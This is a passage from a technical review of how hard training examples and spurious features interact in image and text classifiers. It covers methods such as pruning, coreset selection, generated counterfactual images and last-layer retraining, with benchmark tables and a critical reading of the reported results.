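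They first trained a network on CIFAR-10 and used its early errors to score how hard each image was. They then drew a line through the middle of 100 training images of one class (2% of the class and 0.2% of the training set). To measure how much a new network trained on this data relied on the line, they drew the same line on all test images of another class and counted how many the network assigned to the first class.

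When the line was on the 100 easiest images, the network used it early in training but later stopped, and misclassified almost none of the test images. When the line was on the 100 hardest images, the network's reliance on it stayed the same or grew during training, and it misclassified nearly all the test images.

The force that each example exerts during training explains the difference. Once a network has learned to recognise birds, it may give a sharp photo of a gull on the ocean a 99% probability of being a waterbird. The photo then exerts a force of only 0.01 towards using the water. A blurred photo of a grebe, given a probability of 60%, exerts a force of 0.4, as much as 40 such gull photos. In the four-way table of core and spurious features, the grebe is in the cell that causes no symptoms during training.

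The effect also appeared in text. Mulchandani and Kim removed every sentence pair in the training set that contained a negation word, then added "never" to 100 of the remaining 191,504 pairs, all 100 of which had the label "contradiction".

| Where "never" appeared in training | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 67.4% |
| In the 100 easiest contradictions | 55.2% |
| In the 100 hardest contradictions | 1.0% |

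They conclude that examples with easy core features don't contribute to the reliance, but the easiest pairs still caused a 12-point drop. The hardest pairs caused a much larger one. Some of the hardest pairs may have wrong labels, in which case "never" is the only clue to the given label. The mislabelled gull in front of the forest, which confident learning missed, would have the same effect, because only the forest suggests "landbird".

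### Pruning when the spurious feature is weak

Mulchandani and Kim then removed examples instead of adding features. In one test, a network had to tell men from women in CelebA photographs. Some of the men in the training set wore glasses, but none of the women did. Removing the hardest tenth of the photographs of men with glasses substantially improved accuracy on women with glasses. Removing up to 97% of those photographs, starting with the easiest, did not improve it, so the hardest 3% were enough to keep the network relying on glasses to identify men.

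This version requires knowing who wears glasses. But when the spurious feature is weak, it hardly changes how difficult an example is, so the examples that contain it are spread evenly over the difficulty ranking. One can then remove the same share of the hardest examples from every class without knowing the feature. This improved performance on the worst group in the glasses test, and in another dataset the network mistook fewer dog sleds for skis. Mulchandani and Kim report that removing the hard examples with glasses did not significantly reduce overall accuracy.

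Removing the hardest examples is dangerous when the data has a strong spurious feature. The blurred grebe on a lake then ranks as easy, and the hardest images are mainly pelicans in forests. Fazla and Hashemi report that on Waterbirds, removing the hardest 20% by EL2N left a worst-group accuracy of 28.6%, while removing a random 20% left 79.4%. An engineer who doesn't know the spurious feature can't easily tell whether pruning will cause this harm, so she should test the pruned model on a few images with unusual backgrounds before relying on it.

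For strong features, Mulchandani and Kim use group labels to prune only the hardest examples in the aligned groups.

| Method | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | Sentence pairs, worst group | Sentence pairs, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.8% | 98.1% | 65.9% | 82.8% |
| Group DRO | 86.0% | 93.2% | 77.7% | 81.4% |
| Last layer retrained on balanced groups | 90.2% | 97.0% | 71.5% | 82.5% |
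| Pruning hard aligned examples | 90.9% | 92.5% | 75.9% | 81.1% |

They describe the results as state of the art, but Group DRO does better on the sentence pairs, and their lead on Waterbirds is less than a point. Difficulty may also not be the main reason for the results, because removing any aligned images makes the groups more equal, and on Waterbirds they also equalised the two classes. In Dharmasiri and colleagues' experiments, random selection with balanced groups reached 89.0% using only 5% of the images. The experiments with lines, glasses and the word "never" are much stronger evidence that hard aligned examples cause models to rely on spurious correlations.

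### Scoring the bird and the background separately

Finding the blurred grebe without group labels requires knowing that the bird is hard to recognize even though the image is easy to classify. Fazla and Hashemi get separate scores by training two networks, one after the other.

1. Train the first network for a tenth of the usual number of epochs. After each epoch, give every image a weight of exp(−loss / median loss). An image at a tenth of the median loss gets a weight of 0.90, and one at five times the median gets 0.007. The network therefore concentrates on what it already finds easy, which is mostly the background.
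2. Freeze the first network and train a second one. During this training, add the logarithm of the first network's probabilities to the second network's outputs before computing the loss.
3. Average each image's loss over the epochs of the first network to get its spurious score, and over those of the second to get its core score.

Step 2 stops training from pushing the second network to learn the background again. If the first network gives each background's usual bird a probability of 95%, the sum starts by giving the correct bird 95% for the gull on the ocean and 5% for the pelican in the forest. The gull image therefore pushes the second network with a force of 0.05, and the pelican image with a force of 0.95. When 95% of the images show a bird on its usual background, the pushes towards and away from using the background cancel, and only the push towards recognising birds remains.

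The selection algorithm divides the images into two clusters by their losses under the first network. It first takes the high-loss cluster, which should contain the bias-conflicting images, and then fills the remaining places from the other cluster. For a coreset of at least 40%, it chooses the images with the lowest core scores. For a smaller coreset, it sorts the second cluster into 50 bins by core score and draws equally from each to preserve variety. The table shows the expected result for the familiar images.

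| Training image | Spurious score | Core score | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp gull on the ocean | low | low | fills remaining places |
| Blurred grebe, or the lone phalarope, on a lake | low | high | first to go from a large coreset |
| Sharp pelican in a bamboo forest | high | low | taken first |
| Blurred merganser among trees | high | high | taken first |
| Gull on the ocean, labelled "landbird" | high | high | taken first |

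The scores worked roughly as intended on Waterbirds. The spurious scores had a cosine similarity of 0.82 with difficulty scores from a network trained only on backgrounds, and 0.57 with those from a network trained only on birds. The 0.57 is partly due to the measure itself, because even unrelated lists of positive numbers have a cosine similarity well above zero.

Fazla and Hashemi then trained an ordinary class-balanced network on the selected 10% of Waterbirds. D2, one of the methods they compared, combines difficulty with embedding similarity.

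| Training images | Needs group labels | Worst group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, classes balanced | No | 81.2% | 98.0% |
| All, groups balanced | Yes | 90.0% | 98.2% |
| Random 10% | No | 62.2% | 96.7% |
| Hardest 10% by EL2N | No | 88.1% | 89.5% |
| 10% chosen by D2 with EL2N and CLIP | No | 90.4% | 96.8% |
| 10% chosen by two-stage scores | No | 91.9% | 92.8% |
| Random 10%, groups balanced | Yes | 92.7% | 93.7% |

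The gain over training on all the images is 10.8 points, although the paper's text gives it as 11.33 in one place and 10.44 in another. The gain over D2 is only 1.5 points, and average accuracy is 4 points lower than with D2.

The baselines also depend on the training settings. For the hardest 10% by EL2N, Dharmasiri and colleagues reported 68.5% worst-group accuracy, almost 20 points lower than Fazla and Hashemi reported. Results from the two papers therefore can't be combined into one ranking.

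Most of the gain on Waterbirds seems to come from balancing the groups. Conflicting images make up 5% of the dataset, so a 10% coreset that contains all of them is half conflicting and half aligned. Larger coresets contain more aligned images, and worst-group accuracy falls to 88.6% at 40% and 83.7% at 80%. When Fazla and Hashemi replaced the first stage with the true groups, their method reached 92.1%, no better than random selection with balanced groups, so the core score added nothing measurable on this dataset.

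Choosing by core score may help more on other datasets. When the true groups were known, it gave 88.3% on coloured digits, compared with 71.7% for choosing aligned images at random. On MetaShift with 20% of the data, it gave 85.4% compared with 80.8%, although the results varied by several points between runs. Without group labels, the full method improved on class-balanced training with all the data by 27 points on the digits, 18 on UrbanCars-B and 6 on MetaShift.

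Training on the smaller dataset took as long as training on all the data, because Fazla and Hashemi kept the number of training steps constant. Computing the scores takes about 1.1 times as long as ordinary training, so the whole process takes roughly 2.1 times as long. However, the coreset can be reused for other architectures, three of which gained between 8 and 16 points on Waterbirds when trained on images chosen with a ResNet-50.

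Wrong labels could undo these gains, because a mislabelled gull on the ocean has a high spurious score and is selected for the coreset. If 2% of the labels in Waterbirds were wrong, about 91 of the mislabelled images would show a bird on its usual background. These could make up nearly a fifth of a 480-image coreset, so people should check the labels in the high-scoring cluster before it is used for training.

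## Collecting, augmenting and generating data

Removing images can balance the groups in Waterbirds, but training the network on a pelican it hasn't seen requires a new image. The content of new images determines how much they help and with which failure.

### More data of the same kind

Doubling the size of the Waterbirds training set by the same rule would raise the number of waterbirds on land from 56 to 112, which helps with rarity. If phalaropes make up 1 in 4,795 pictures, a training set of the original size has a 37% chance of containing none, and one twice as large has a 14% chance. New pictures also add variety that repeating existing pictures doesn't, as Bell and Sagun found with extra faces in FairFace.

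Doubling the data would still leave 95% of the birds on their usual background. Training would still push the network towards the background until its confidence reached 95%, because that threshold depends only on the share of aligned images. More data does help indirectly, because 112 exceptions are harder to memorise than 56. A constant supply of new examples let the networks in *Complexity Matters* learn the core feature eventually, but few people can keep collecting new photographs indefinitely.

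To remove the correlation, the engineer has to collect more examples of the rare combinations. Waterbirds would need 3,314 more landbirds on water and 1,001 more waterbirds on land to put half of each kind of bird on each background. Collecting only the extra waterbirds isn't enough, because 85% of the pictures with water backgrounds would still show waterbirds, compared with only 23% of those with land backgrounds.

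### What flips and crops can do

Augmentation makes altered copies of the images she already has and keeps their labels. The alterations are usually small and random, such as mirroring a picture or cropping its edges. Augmentation can help with examples that are hard because they are rare. The network trains on copies that show the only phalarope facing both ways and in several positions, so it can't fit the bird by memorising one exact arrangement of pixels.

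Flipping an image does not remove a spurious background cue, because a forest is still recognizable when mirrored. Random cropping can even strengthen the cue, because a crop that misses a small grebe leaves a picture of a lake labeled "waterbird".

An augmentation breaks a correlation only if it changes the spurious feature independently of the label. Suppose it replaces each background with probability *r*, choosing water or land at random, and *a* is the original share of aligned images. Then

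new share of aligned images = (1 − *r*) · *a* + *r*/2

With *a* = 0.95, replacing half of the backgrounds lowers the share to 72.5%, and replacing all lowers it to 50%. Under Fazla and Hashemi's condition, the network learns the bird faster at 72.5% even if the background is twice as strong, because 2 × 0.45 = 0.9 is less than 1.

Replacing the backgrounds requires knowing that the background is the problem and being able to cut out the bird. The engineer also has to treat both classes alike, because if only the waterbirds got new backgrounds, the cut edges around them would become a new spurious feature.

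### Generating hard examples

An image generator can supply pictures that nobody has taken. The generators here are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step, usually guided by a text prompt. *Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice* uses one to train a classifier entirely on generated images, and adds new ones where the classifier is unsure:

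1. Generate an initial training set from the names of the classes, and start training.
2. Check the classifier regularly on real photographs. When its accuracy has stopped improving for a set number of checks, generate a new batch.
3. While generating each new image, estimate what the finished picture will look like, compute the entropy of the classifier's probabilities for it, and nudge the image in the direction that raises the entropy. A coefficient ω sets the size of the nudge.
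4. Add the new images to the old ones and continue training.

The batches come in rounds because hardness changes during training. Images that the classifier got wrong when they were added to the training set had lower error rates earlier.

On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, 400,000 images made by Deliberate Practice gave the same accuracy as 3 million from a static dataset, which is generated all at once without feedback from the classifier. On the full 1,000 classes, 640,000 images did better than 13 million static ones. A guided image takes 1.82 times as long to generate, but the method still used about a fifth as much computation as generating a large pool and keeping the most uncertain images.

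These gains are relative to other generated data. In the longest run on the full ImageNet, training on 9.1 million generated images gave 55.1% accuracy on real photographs, compared with 82.6% from training on 1.3 million real ones. Too much guidance also lowered accuracy, probably because some of the most uncertain images are harmful outliers, such as an image labeled "school bus" that no longer clearly shows one.

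Uncertainty is a poor guide to spurious features because a network that relies on them can be confidently wrong. If it gives a pelican in a forest a 5% probability of being a waterbird, the entropy is only 0.20, against 0.69 for an even guess. The guidance would therefore steer away from such pictures and towards ones with, say, half a lake and half a forest.

### Blending images across groups

LISA, the method in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Robustness via Selective Augmentation* (2022), breaks the correlation without a generator. It builds on mixup, which blends two training images and their labels in the same proportion:

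new image = *λ* · (image 1) + (1 − *λ*) · (image 2)

new label = *λ* · (label 1) + (1 − *λ*) · (label 2)

Ordinary mixup blends two randomly chosen images using a random weight *λ* between 0 and 1. When it blends a waterbird with a landbird from the Waterbirds training set, both have their usual background about 90% of the time. In those cases, a blend that is 70% waterbird also has a background that is 70% water, so the correlation between bird and background remains.

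LISA pairs images in two ways. It can blend two images with the same label and different backgrounds, such as a gull on the ocean and a pelican in a forest, so that the proportion of water varies while the label stays "waterbird". It can also blend two images with the same background and different labels, such as a gull and a grouse both on a lake, so that the label varies while the background stays the same.

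As a control, the paper also blended images only within a group, which adds variety but does not weaken the correlation. LISA did better than both this control and ordinary mixup, even when those two methods gave extra weight to small groups. All three use the same kind of blending, so LISA's advantage probably comes from how it chooses pairs.

LISA needs the group of every training image to choose the pairs, and the training set must contain suitable images to pair. It did about as well as Group DRO on Waterbirds and CelebA. On a version of MetaShift in which cats appear with beds or sofas and dogs with benches or bikes, its worst-group accuracy was 59.8%, while ordinary training reached between 64% and 67%. No background in that training set appears with both animals, so the second kind of pair doesn't exist, which may explain LISA's lower accuracy.

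### Repainting the bird

*Leveraging Text-to-Image Generation for Handling Spurious Correlation* (Yazdan Parast, Azam and Akhtar, 2025) creates the missing combinations by keeping the background and replacing the bird. The method, DDB, selects the images in each class on which an ordinary network has the lowest loss, since these are mostly bias-aligned. A segmentation model finds the bird from a text prompt, and a diffusion model repaints that area as the other kind of bird, so that a gull on the ocean becomes a landbird on the ocean.

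The method repaints only the bird, so the user has to name the object to repaint but doesn't have to identify the spurious feature. It also uses 20 to 40 images from the small groups in each class to teach the generator what each kind of bird looks like, and group labels on the validation set to choose its settings.

Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.6% to 93.0% on Waterbirds, from 42.2% to 85.8% on CelebA and from 67.0% to 81.2% on MetaShift. Retraining only the last layer on balanced groups, which needs no generator, had reached 92.9%, 88.3% and 72.8% on the same datasets. The only clear gain over this baseline is on MetaShift. The Waterbirds figure may be partly luck, because it comes from teaching the generator with 30 images, while 10, 20 or 40 images gave between 89.9% and 90.5%.

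### Generating more of the rare clusters

Luo, Zhao and Liu (2026), in *SAGE*, try to do without group labels altogether. They cluster the images of each class by their CLIP embeddings, on the assumption that pictures with the same background will often end up together. They then fine-tune a diffusion model so that it can draw each class in the style of each cluster, and generate as many new images as the training set already has. The smaller the cluster, the more of them it gets:

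chance of generating from a cluster ∝ 1 / (number of training images in the cluster)

A cluster of 25 images is 20 times as likely to be chosen as a cluster of 500. Before sampling, the method merges clusters for which the generator produces nearly the same images, since duplicates would otherwise get too many images. It also generates a second set, with equal numbers from every merged cluster, to retrain the classifier's last layer.

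Their experiments separate the effects of these steps on worst-group accuracy. The fourth row gives the best of three sizes for the balanced set.

| Training data | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | 73.2% | 44.6% | 64.2% |
| With generated images from class names alone | 70.5% | 44.1% | 65.6% |
| With generated images from rare clusters | 77.5% | 49.8% | 70.3% |
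| Original images, last layer retrained on the balanced generated set | 88.6% | 82.6% | 73.4% |
| Images from rare clusters, then last layer retrained | 89.5% | 85.7% | 79.1% |

Prompting with only the class name did almost nothing, and on Waterbirds it made the results slightly worse. A generator trained on ordinary photographs will usually draw a waterbird on water. The images from rare clusters helped by four to six points, but most of the improvement on Waterbirds and CelebA came from retraining the last layer.

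The clusters match the spurious feature less well than they seem to. Luo and colleagues report that 93.7% of Waterbirds images share the most common background of their cluster. Putting each class into a single cluster would already give 86% on the combined training and validation images they used for this check.

The birds in a rare cluster may also share an unusual pose rather than a background, and generating more of them could help with hard examples. But a few gulls mislabelled "landbird" might form a cluster within that class, and the method would then generate many more gulls with the wrong label.

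### Where generation fails

Editing works worst on images whose core feature is hard to see. Yazdan Parast and colleagues tried to turn dogs into cats in 400 images but discarded 299 of them, because in many the dog was tiny or missing. On CelebA, where the method repaints hair, the segmentation model had trouble with people who were bald or wore hats, and it sometimes selected the whole face. A blurred merganser among trees would cause similar problems.

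To filter out such failures, they keep an edited image only if the ordinary network becomes less confident in the old label and the repainted area contributes enough to the new one. Filtering raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 91.3% to 93.0%. But the network used for filtering relies on backgrounds itself, so it may still classify a perfectly painted grouse on the ocean as a waterbird. The filter would then remove one of the most useful images in the set.

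Generation can also leave traces, such as unusual textures or smooth edges, that become a new spurious feature. On Waterbirds, Yazdan Parast and colleagues kept 769 landbirds that they had turned into waterbirds and 719 waterbirds that they had turned into landbirds, nearly all on the background typical of the other class. Edited birds therefore make up about 93% of the waterbirds on land in the new training set. The traces alone barely help predict the label, since they are about equally common in both classes, but they help a lot when combined with the background, because a bird with traces nearly always belongs to the class not usually found there. A network could learn to predict the class that matches the background unless it detects traces, and the opposite class if it does. This rule would fit about 96% of the training images but still classify a real pelican in a forest as a landbird.

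The high accuracy on unedited test images shows that this didn't happen to any great extent. The rule has the form of an exclusive-or, which networks learn more slowly than a single feature. Still, to reduce the risk, an earlier method described by Luo and colleagues trains first on balanced generated images and then on real ones, so that the two never mix. Repainting some gulls as gulls would be another precaution, since every group would then contain traces of repainting. It would also guard against the drop in ordinary accuracy that followed fine-tuning on SpuriVerse, where the most striking feature was misleading in every generated image.

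### Counterfactual distillation

Some methods use the network itself to find which feature needs editing. Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) changes each image just enough to change the network's prediction. A teacher, which can be a person or another model, then checks whether the class has really changed.

Suppose the edit replaces the ocean behind a gull with a forest and leaves the gull unchanged. The network now classifies the picture as a landbird, but the teacher still classifies it as a waterbird, so the method adds the picture to the training set as a waterbird. If the edit instead turns the gull into a grouse, the teacher also classifies it as a landbird, and the method discards the picture. Nobody has to name the spurious feature or label groups, and the method works even if the training set contains no waterbirds on land.

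The edits must look realistic, because changes too small for people to see can also flip a network's answer and would reveal nothing about backgrounds. The method therefore edits images with a diffusion model, guided by the gradients of a smoothed copy of the network.

### When the small groups are nearly absent

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compared CFKD with other corrections on very little data. For four of its five datasets, the study used 800 training and 200 validation images. Each of these four datasets had two versions, one with two small groups out of four and one with a single small group. Each small group had 8 images in training and 2 in validation. The fifth dataset, microscope images of ovarian follicles, kept its natural proportions, with 93 training images in the smallest group.

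They trained one ResNet-18 from scratch for each version and then applied every correction to that same network. The table shows worst-group accuracy, starting with the version that has two small groups. Group DRO and last-layer retraining used the true group labels.

| Task | Spurious feature | Uncorrected | Last layer retrained | Group DRO | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark or bright square | Brightness of the background | 1.8% / 12.0% | 4.8% / 50.0% | 50.3% / 58.8% | 88.3% / 78.0% |
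| Smiling or not | Opacity of a watermark | 7.3% / 1.0% | 34.1% / 1.5% | 4.8% / 42.7% | 51.2% / 84.4% |
| Blond or not | Gender | 38.2% / 40.6% | 35.8% / 41.8% | 39.4% / 43.0% | 52.1% / 67.9% |
| Cancer in tissue | Colour cast of the hospital's images | 9.2% / 42.1% | 23.0% / 60.5% | 53.9% / 75.6% | 45.9% / 36.2% |
| Maturity of follicles | Size of the follicle | 48.1% | 70.8% | 66.7% | 66.7% |

CFKD did far better than the other corrections on the first three tasks. On the tissue images, Group DRO did better than CFKD in both versions, and CFKD lowered worst-group performance in one of them. The follicle test set has only about 150 images, so the differences between corrections there may reflect only one or two images.

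The comparison favours CFKD in two ways. First, its teacher was a model that Delzer and Bender had trained on a balanced version of each dataset, which gave CFKD information that the other methods did not have. They intended the teacher to stand in for a human expert, but an expert would have had to judge about 4,000 edited images per dataset. Second, last-layer retraining had to reuse 32 images from the original training set, because reserving new ones for it would have been unfair to the other methods. The network usually classified all 32 correctly already, so the loss was close to zero and the last layer hardly changed.

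Delzer and Bender's results count against another of their suggestions, that retraining the last layer may not be enough for simple features such as brightness, which earlier layers may represent better. They retrained only the last layer for CFKD too, and its worst-group accuracy on the squares was 88.3%, compared with 4.8%, so the new images seem to explain the improvement.

They warn most strongly about choosing a model. With two validation images from a small group, measured accuracy on that group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A model that is right half the time on the group gets both images right a quarter of the time. Among 20 such models with independent errors, at least one would almost certainly get both right. Delzer and Bender tuned a method that removes the spurious feature's direction from the network's internal representation. For one version of the hair-colour task, applying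 it after the first layer worked best on the validation images, but applying it after the sixth worked best on the test images.

They also tried to find the groups automatically, by clustering maps of the pixels the network relied on. This gave usable labels for only five of the nine dataset versions. On the hair-colour task, the clusters often matched background colour instead of gender. For CFKD, they avoided group labels even when choosing how long to train, which they based on the share of edits where the teacher agreed that the class had changed.

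## Changing the model or the way it is trained

An engineer who can't get suitable new photographs can keep her data and change the network or how she trains it. She can use a larger network, start from one already trained on other images, retrain only part of it, or alter how gradient descent runs. Several of these changes help with blurred grebes or with pelicans in forests, but not both.

### Larger and pretrained networks

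Capacity matters for hard examples because a network needs enough units to represent a complex core feature. *Complexity Matters* explains how a spurious feature can use up some of that capacity. In the one-hidden-layer network it analyses, units that have specialised in the spurious feature stop receiving any gradient that would help them learn the core feature, so a small network may have too few other units to learn it at all. Extra width also reduced Bell and Sagun's amplification factor to almost 1.

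Pretraining helps in a similar way. A network already trained on a large and varied collection of photographs can detect beaks and feathers, so it only needs the 56 waterbirds on land to learn which of its features to use.

But making a model larger can also increase its reliance on a spurious feature. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020), also by Sagawa and colleagues, notes that a large network can fit every training image whichever rule it follows, by memorising the exceptions. Each memorised image makes the network's weights a little larger, and training favours small weights, so the network tends to adopt the rule with the fewest exceptions.

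Suppose 80 of the birds in the earlier set of 1,000 photographs are too blurred to recognise. These invented counts show how many images each rule would leave for the network to memorise.

| Training set | Left by the background rule | Left by the bird rule |
|---|---|---|
| 950 aligned, 50 conflicting | 50 | 80 |
| The same, but a tenth of the backgrounds are unreadable | 145 | 80 |
| 500 aligned, 500 conflicting | 500 | 80 |
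| 50 aligned, 50 conflicting | 50 | 8 |

In the first row, a large network classifies images by their background. Giving each conflicting image 19 times the weight doesn't change that, because the network fits all the images anyway and the number of exceptions stays the same. The weights do affect a small network that can't memorise 50 images. The images that the background rule gets wrong now carry half of the total weight, so the network does better by learning to recognise birds.

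In the paper's experiments on CelebA and Waterbirds, which gave extra weight to the small groups, larger models had lower average error but higher error on the worst group. The effect reversed when the groups were closer in size or the spurious feature was a weaker cue, as in the second and third rows. Discarding majority images until the groups were equal in size, as in the last row, also gave large models a low worst-group error. That fits the later success of Dharmasiri and colleagues with small balanced selections from Waterbirds.

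The first row also suggests that hard examples can make a network rely on backgrounds. If the engineer replaced 40 of the blurred birds with sharp ones, the bird rule would leave only 40 exceptions, and the large network would learn it instead.

Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, study ordinary training without group weights and find that a penalty on large weights can make a model rely on spurious features, even without memorising exceptions. They measure this reliance by keeping the background of a boat image, putting an unrelated object such as a truck in front of it, and computing the covariance between the model's output and the original label, "boat". In linear regression with enough data, this covariance is about zero without the penalty. It rises as the penalty grows from zero, and falls again only when the penalty is so large that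 it shrinks all the outputs.

A case with two inputs shows why. The bird input is 1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and the background input is 1 for water and −1 for land. If they agree in 95% of images, their correlation is 0.9. The label equals the bird input, so without a penalty the best weights are 1 for the bird and 0 for the background. With a penalty of 0.1 times the sum of the squared weights, the best weights are 0.725 and 0.225. Splitting the weight between two correlated inputs lowers the sum of squares from 1 to 0.58, and this reduces the penalty by more than the slight rise in prediction error.

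Bombari and Mondelli then prove that a very wide network in which only the last layer trains behaves like linear regression with such a penalty, even when nobody has added one. The size of this built-in penalty depends on the activation function and shrinks as the training set grows. It stops depending on the network's width once the width is much larger than the number of training examples. In this model, therefore, more data reduces reliance on the background, but making a huge network even wider has no effect on it.

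They also show that, under certain conditions, the penalty that gives the lowest ordinary test loss lies in the range where reliance on the spurious feature still rises with the penalty. An engineer who tunes the penalty on validation images with the usual backgrounds will therefore tend to choose a model that relies on those backgrounds.

The limited recent evidence on pretrained models doesn't suggest that pretraining removes the problem. In *Corner Cases*, Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025) built a synthetic version of ImageNet that varies the background and the object's size and position. Most of the pretrained models they tested relied heavily on the background when the object was small and far from the centre. Difficulty and spurious correlation thus reinforced each other, and existing methods for reducing spurious reliance did little to improve performance on the worst groups in these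 images.

*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) trained strong "student" models on new images labeled by weaker "teacher" models. When the teachers had learned a spurious correlation and the new images had the same share of bias-conflicting examples as the original data, the students outperformed their teachers on average on all four datasets. This advantage shrank as the new images became more balanced, probably because biased teachers mislabel bias-conflicting images, such as pelicans in forests, so a more balanced set gives the students more wrong labels. When the teachers were trained on balanced data, the advantage grew as the new images became more balanced.

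### Retraining the last layer

If a network can already recognise birds but gives too much weight to backgrounds, changing how it combines its features may be enough. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson proposed a way to do this in 2022, called deep feature reweighting, which is the DFR of the earlier comparison table:

1. Train the whole network in the ordinary way.
2. Freeze every layer except the last. The frozen layers turn each image into a list of numbers, its representation.
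3. Collect a small set of images with equal numbers from every group, preferably images that the network hasn't trained on.
4. Discard the old last layer and fit a new one to the representations of these images, with a penalty on large weights.

The last layer is a linear classifier, so step 4 takes very little computation. The method's success on Waterbirds and other benchmarks showed that networks trained in the ordinary way had often learned the core feature, even though their predictions relied on the spurious one.

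*Complexity Matters* looked for the reason by retraining the last layer of the same network twice, once to predict the core feature and once to predict the spurious one. Very few units had large weights both times, so the network had mostly represented the two features in separate units. Retraining on balanced groups reduced the weights on the spurious units. It helped most early in training, and a small amount of balanced data brought most of the improvement.

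The paper's simplified model shows why ordinary training leaves those weights in place. Let *c* be the evidence the network gets from the bird, *s* the evidence from the background and *a* the share of aligned images. With σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), which turns evidence into a probability,

average loss = −*a* · log σ(*c* + *s*) − (1 − *a*) · log σ(*c* − *s*)

With *a* = 0.95, the best value of *s* is 2.94 if the network has learned nothing about birds, and 1.58 if *c* = 3. *Complexity Matters* states that the best *s* goes to zero as *c* grows without limit, but the formula gives a limit of ½ · log(*a*/(1 − *a*)), or 1.47. The network keeps using the background, even though it becomes unimportant next to very strong evidence from the bird. If half of the images are aligned, the best *s* is zero for any *c*.

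The remaining 1.5 or so matters mainly for birds that are hard to classify. These probabilities of the right answer assume that the network gets evidence of 3 from a sharp image of a bird and 1 from a blurred one.

| Image | Background evidence of 1.5 | After removing it |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp pelican in a forest | 82% | 95% |
| Blurred merganser among trees | 38% | 73% |
| Blurred grebe on a lake | 92% | 73% |

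Retraining the last layer corrects the model's error on the merganser but also removes evidence that helped with the grebe. The new layer can't recover bird details that the frozen layers have discarded.

Du (2023), in *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks*, tested that limit by attaching handwritten digits to small photographs. In training, one digit appeared only with cars and cats, and another only with trucks and dogs. The digit narrowed four classes to two, so the network only had to tell a vehicle from an animal. In the test set, any digit could appear with any photograph. When a dog appeared with the first digit, the network labelled it a cat 99% of the time.

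| Network | Right class | Vehicle or animal right |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the digits | 49.2% | 96.8% |
| The same, last layer retrained | 68.1% | 97.6% |
| Trained on photographs alone | 87.8% | 98.3% |

Retraining the last layer recovered about half of the lost accuracy. The network had kept the distinction between vehicles and animals, which the digit did not indicate, but had learned too little about the differences between cats and dogs. Du's training data contained no exceptions to the correlation, which makes it a more extreme case than Waterbirds. The networks of Shah and colleagues that ignored 49 complex numbers may also have learned too little for a new last layer to use.

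Retraining can also fail because the network has already memorised the balanced images, which come from the original training set. An engineer can tell the two causes apart by retraining on new images and then checking the sharp birds. If the network still confuses sharp pelicans with grouse on every kind of background, the frozen layers have probably not learned enough about birds.

### Training against a biased model

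Another approach tries to make the network learn the core feature in the first place. It uses the same two-stage training as Fazla and Hashemi's core score. The engineer freezes a model that relies on the spurious feature, for example because it has seen only backgrounds, and trains the main network on the combined prediction

combined output = log(biased model's probabilities) + (main network's outputs)

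She uses the main network alone once training is over.

In the table, the biased model gives 90% probability to the bird that usually appears with each background. "Push" is how strongly each image affects training, calculated as 1 minus the probability of the given label. The main network's probabilities are invented.

| Training image | Biased model | Main network | Combined | Push without the biased model | Push with it |
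|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp gull on the ocean | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.40 | 0.07 |
| Blurred grebe on a lake | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Sharp pelican in a forest | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.86 |
| Gull on the ocean, labelled "landbird" | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.93 |

For the pelican, the two models' odds multiply to (0.1/0.9) × (0.6/0.4) = 0.17, which is a probability of 0.14. The gull has little influence because its background already predicts its label, while the pelican has a lot because its background predicts the wrong one. The mislabelled gull in the last row has the most influence, because its background also predicts a different label from the one it was given, and the main network gives that wrong label a low probability too.

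The method also makes little use of the grebe. The grebe's push falls from 0.50 to 0.10 because the lake predicts its label, although the network could still learn a lot from such birds.

Han, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *General Greedy De-bias Learning*, extend the approach to several spurious features. They train one biased model per feature, each on the part of the labels that the earlier models do not explain, and then train the main network on what remains. For questions about images, a biased model might be given only the question, and could then learn to answer "yellow" to any question about the colour of a banana.

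They found that if the biased models predict most of the data correctly and with confidence, the main network gets too few examples to learn some of the labels, and accuracy on ordinary test data falls. Their solution is to train on all examples at first and gradually shift the emphasis to those the biased models predict poorly. They report that this gives a better balance between accuracy on ordinary test data and accuracy on data in which the correlation has changed.

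The biased model must also rely on the spurious feature and not the core one. If it has learned to recognise birds as well as backgrounds, it explains away the evidence that the main network should learn from. This can happen when the biased model is an ordinary network stopped early. *Complexity Matters* tested two methods that infer the small groups from such a network, Just Train Twice and SPARE. They worked when the spurious feature was far simpler than the core one. When the two were closer in complexity, the intersection over union of the inferred and true groups stayed below 0.5, and showing the inferred group more often did not improve worst-group accuracy.

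### Large learning rates

Barsbey and colleagues found that an ordinary setting, the learning rate, can have a similar effect without any biased model. They trained networks at a range of constant learning rates, excluding those at which training broke down, until the networks classified every training image correctly. The tests covered artificial features, digits whose colour predicted the label, photographs with digits attached, CelebA and Waterbirds. The architectures ranged from small fully connected networks to a pretrained transformer, which they trained with a more standard procedure.

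Across these datasets, larger learning rates generally gave higher accuracy on test sets without the spurious correlation, or on the worst group. They also made the networks easier to shrink by removing units. When the researchers judged robustness, ease of shrinking and use of the core feature together, large learning rates did as well as or better than changes to batch size, momentum, weight penalties or focal loss. The published curves rescale each measure, so they show the direction of the effect more clearly than its size.

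Their explanation is that large steps make the network's outputs grow quickly while it still relies on the spurious feature. It then makes very confident mistakes on bias-conflicting images, and these mistakes dominate the loss. The set of 1,000 photographs shows how the balance changes if the network uses only the background.

| Confidence in the background | Push towards it from 950 aligned images | Push away from it from 50 conflicting images |
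|---|---|---|
| 88% | 114 | 44 |
| 95% | 47.5 | 47.5 |
| 98% | 19 | 49 |
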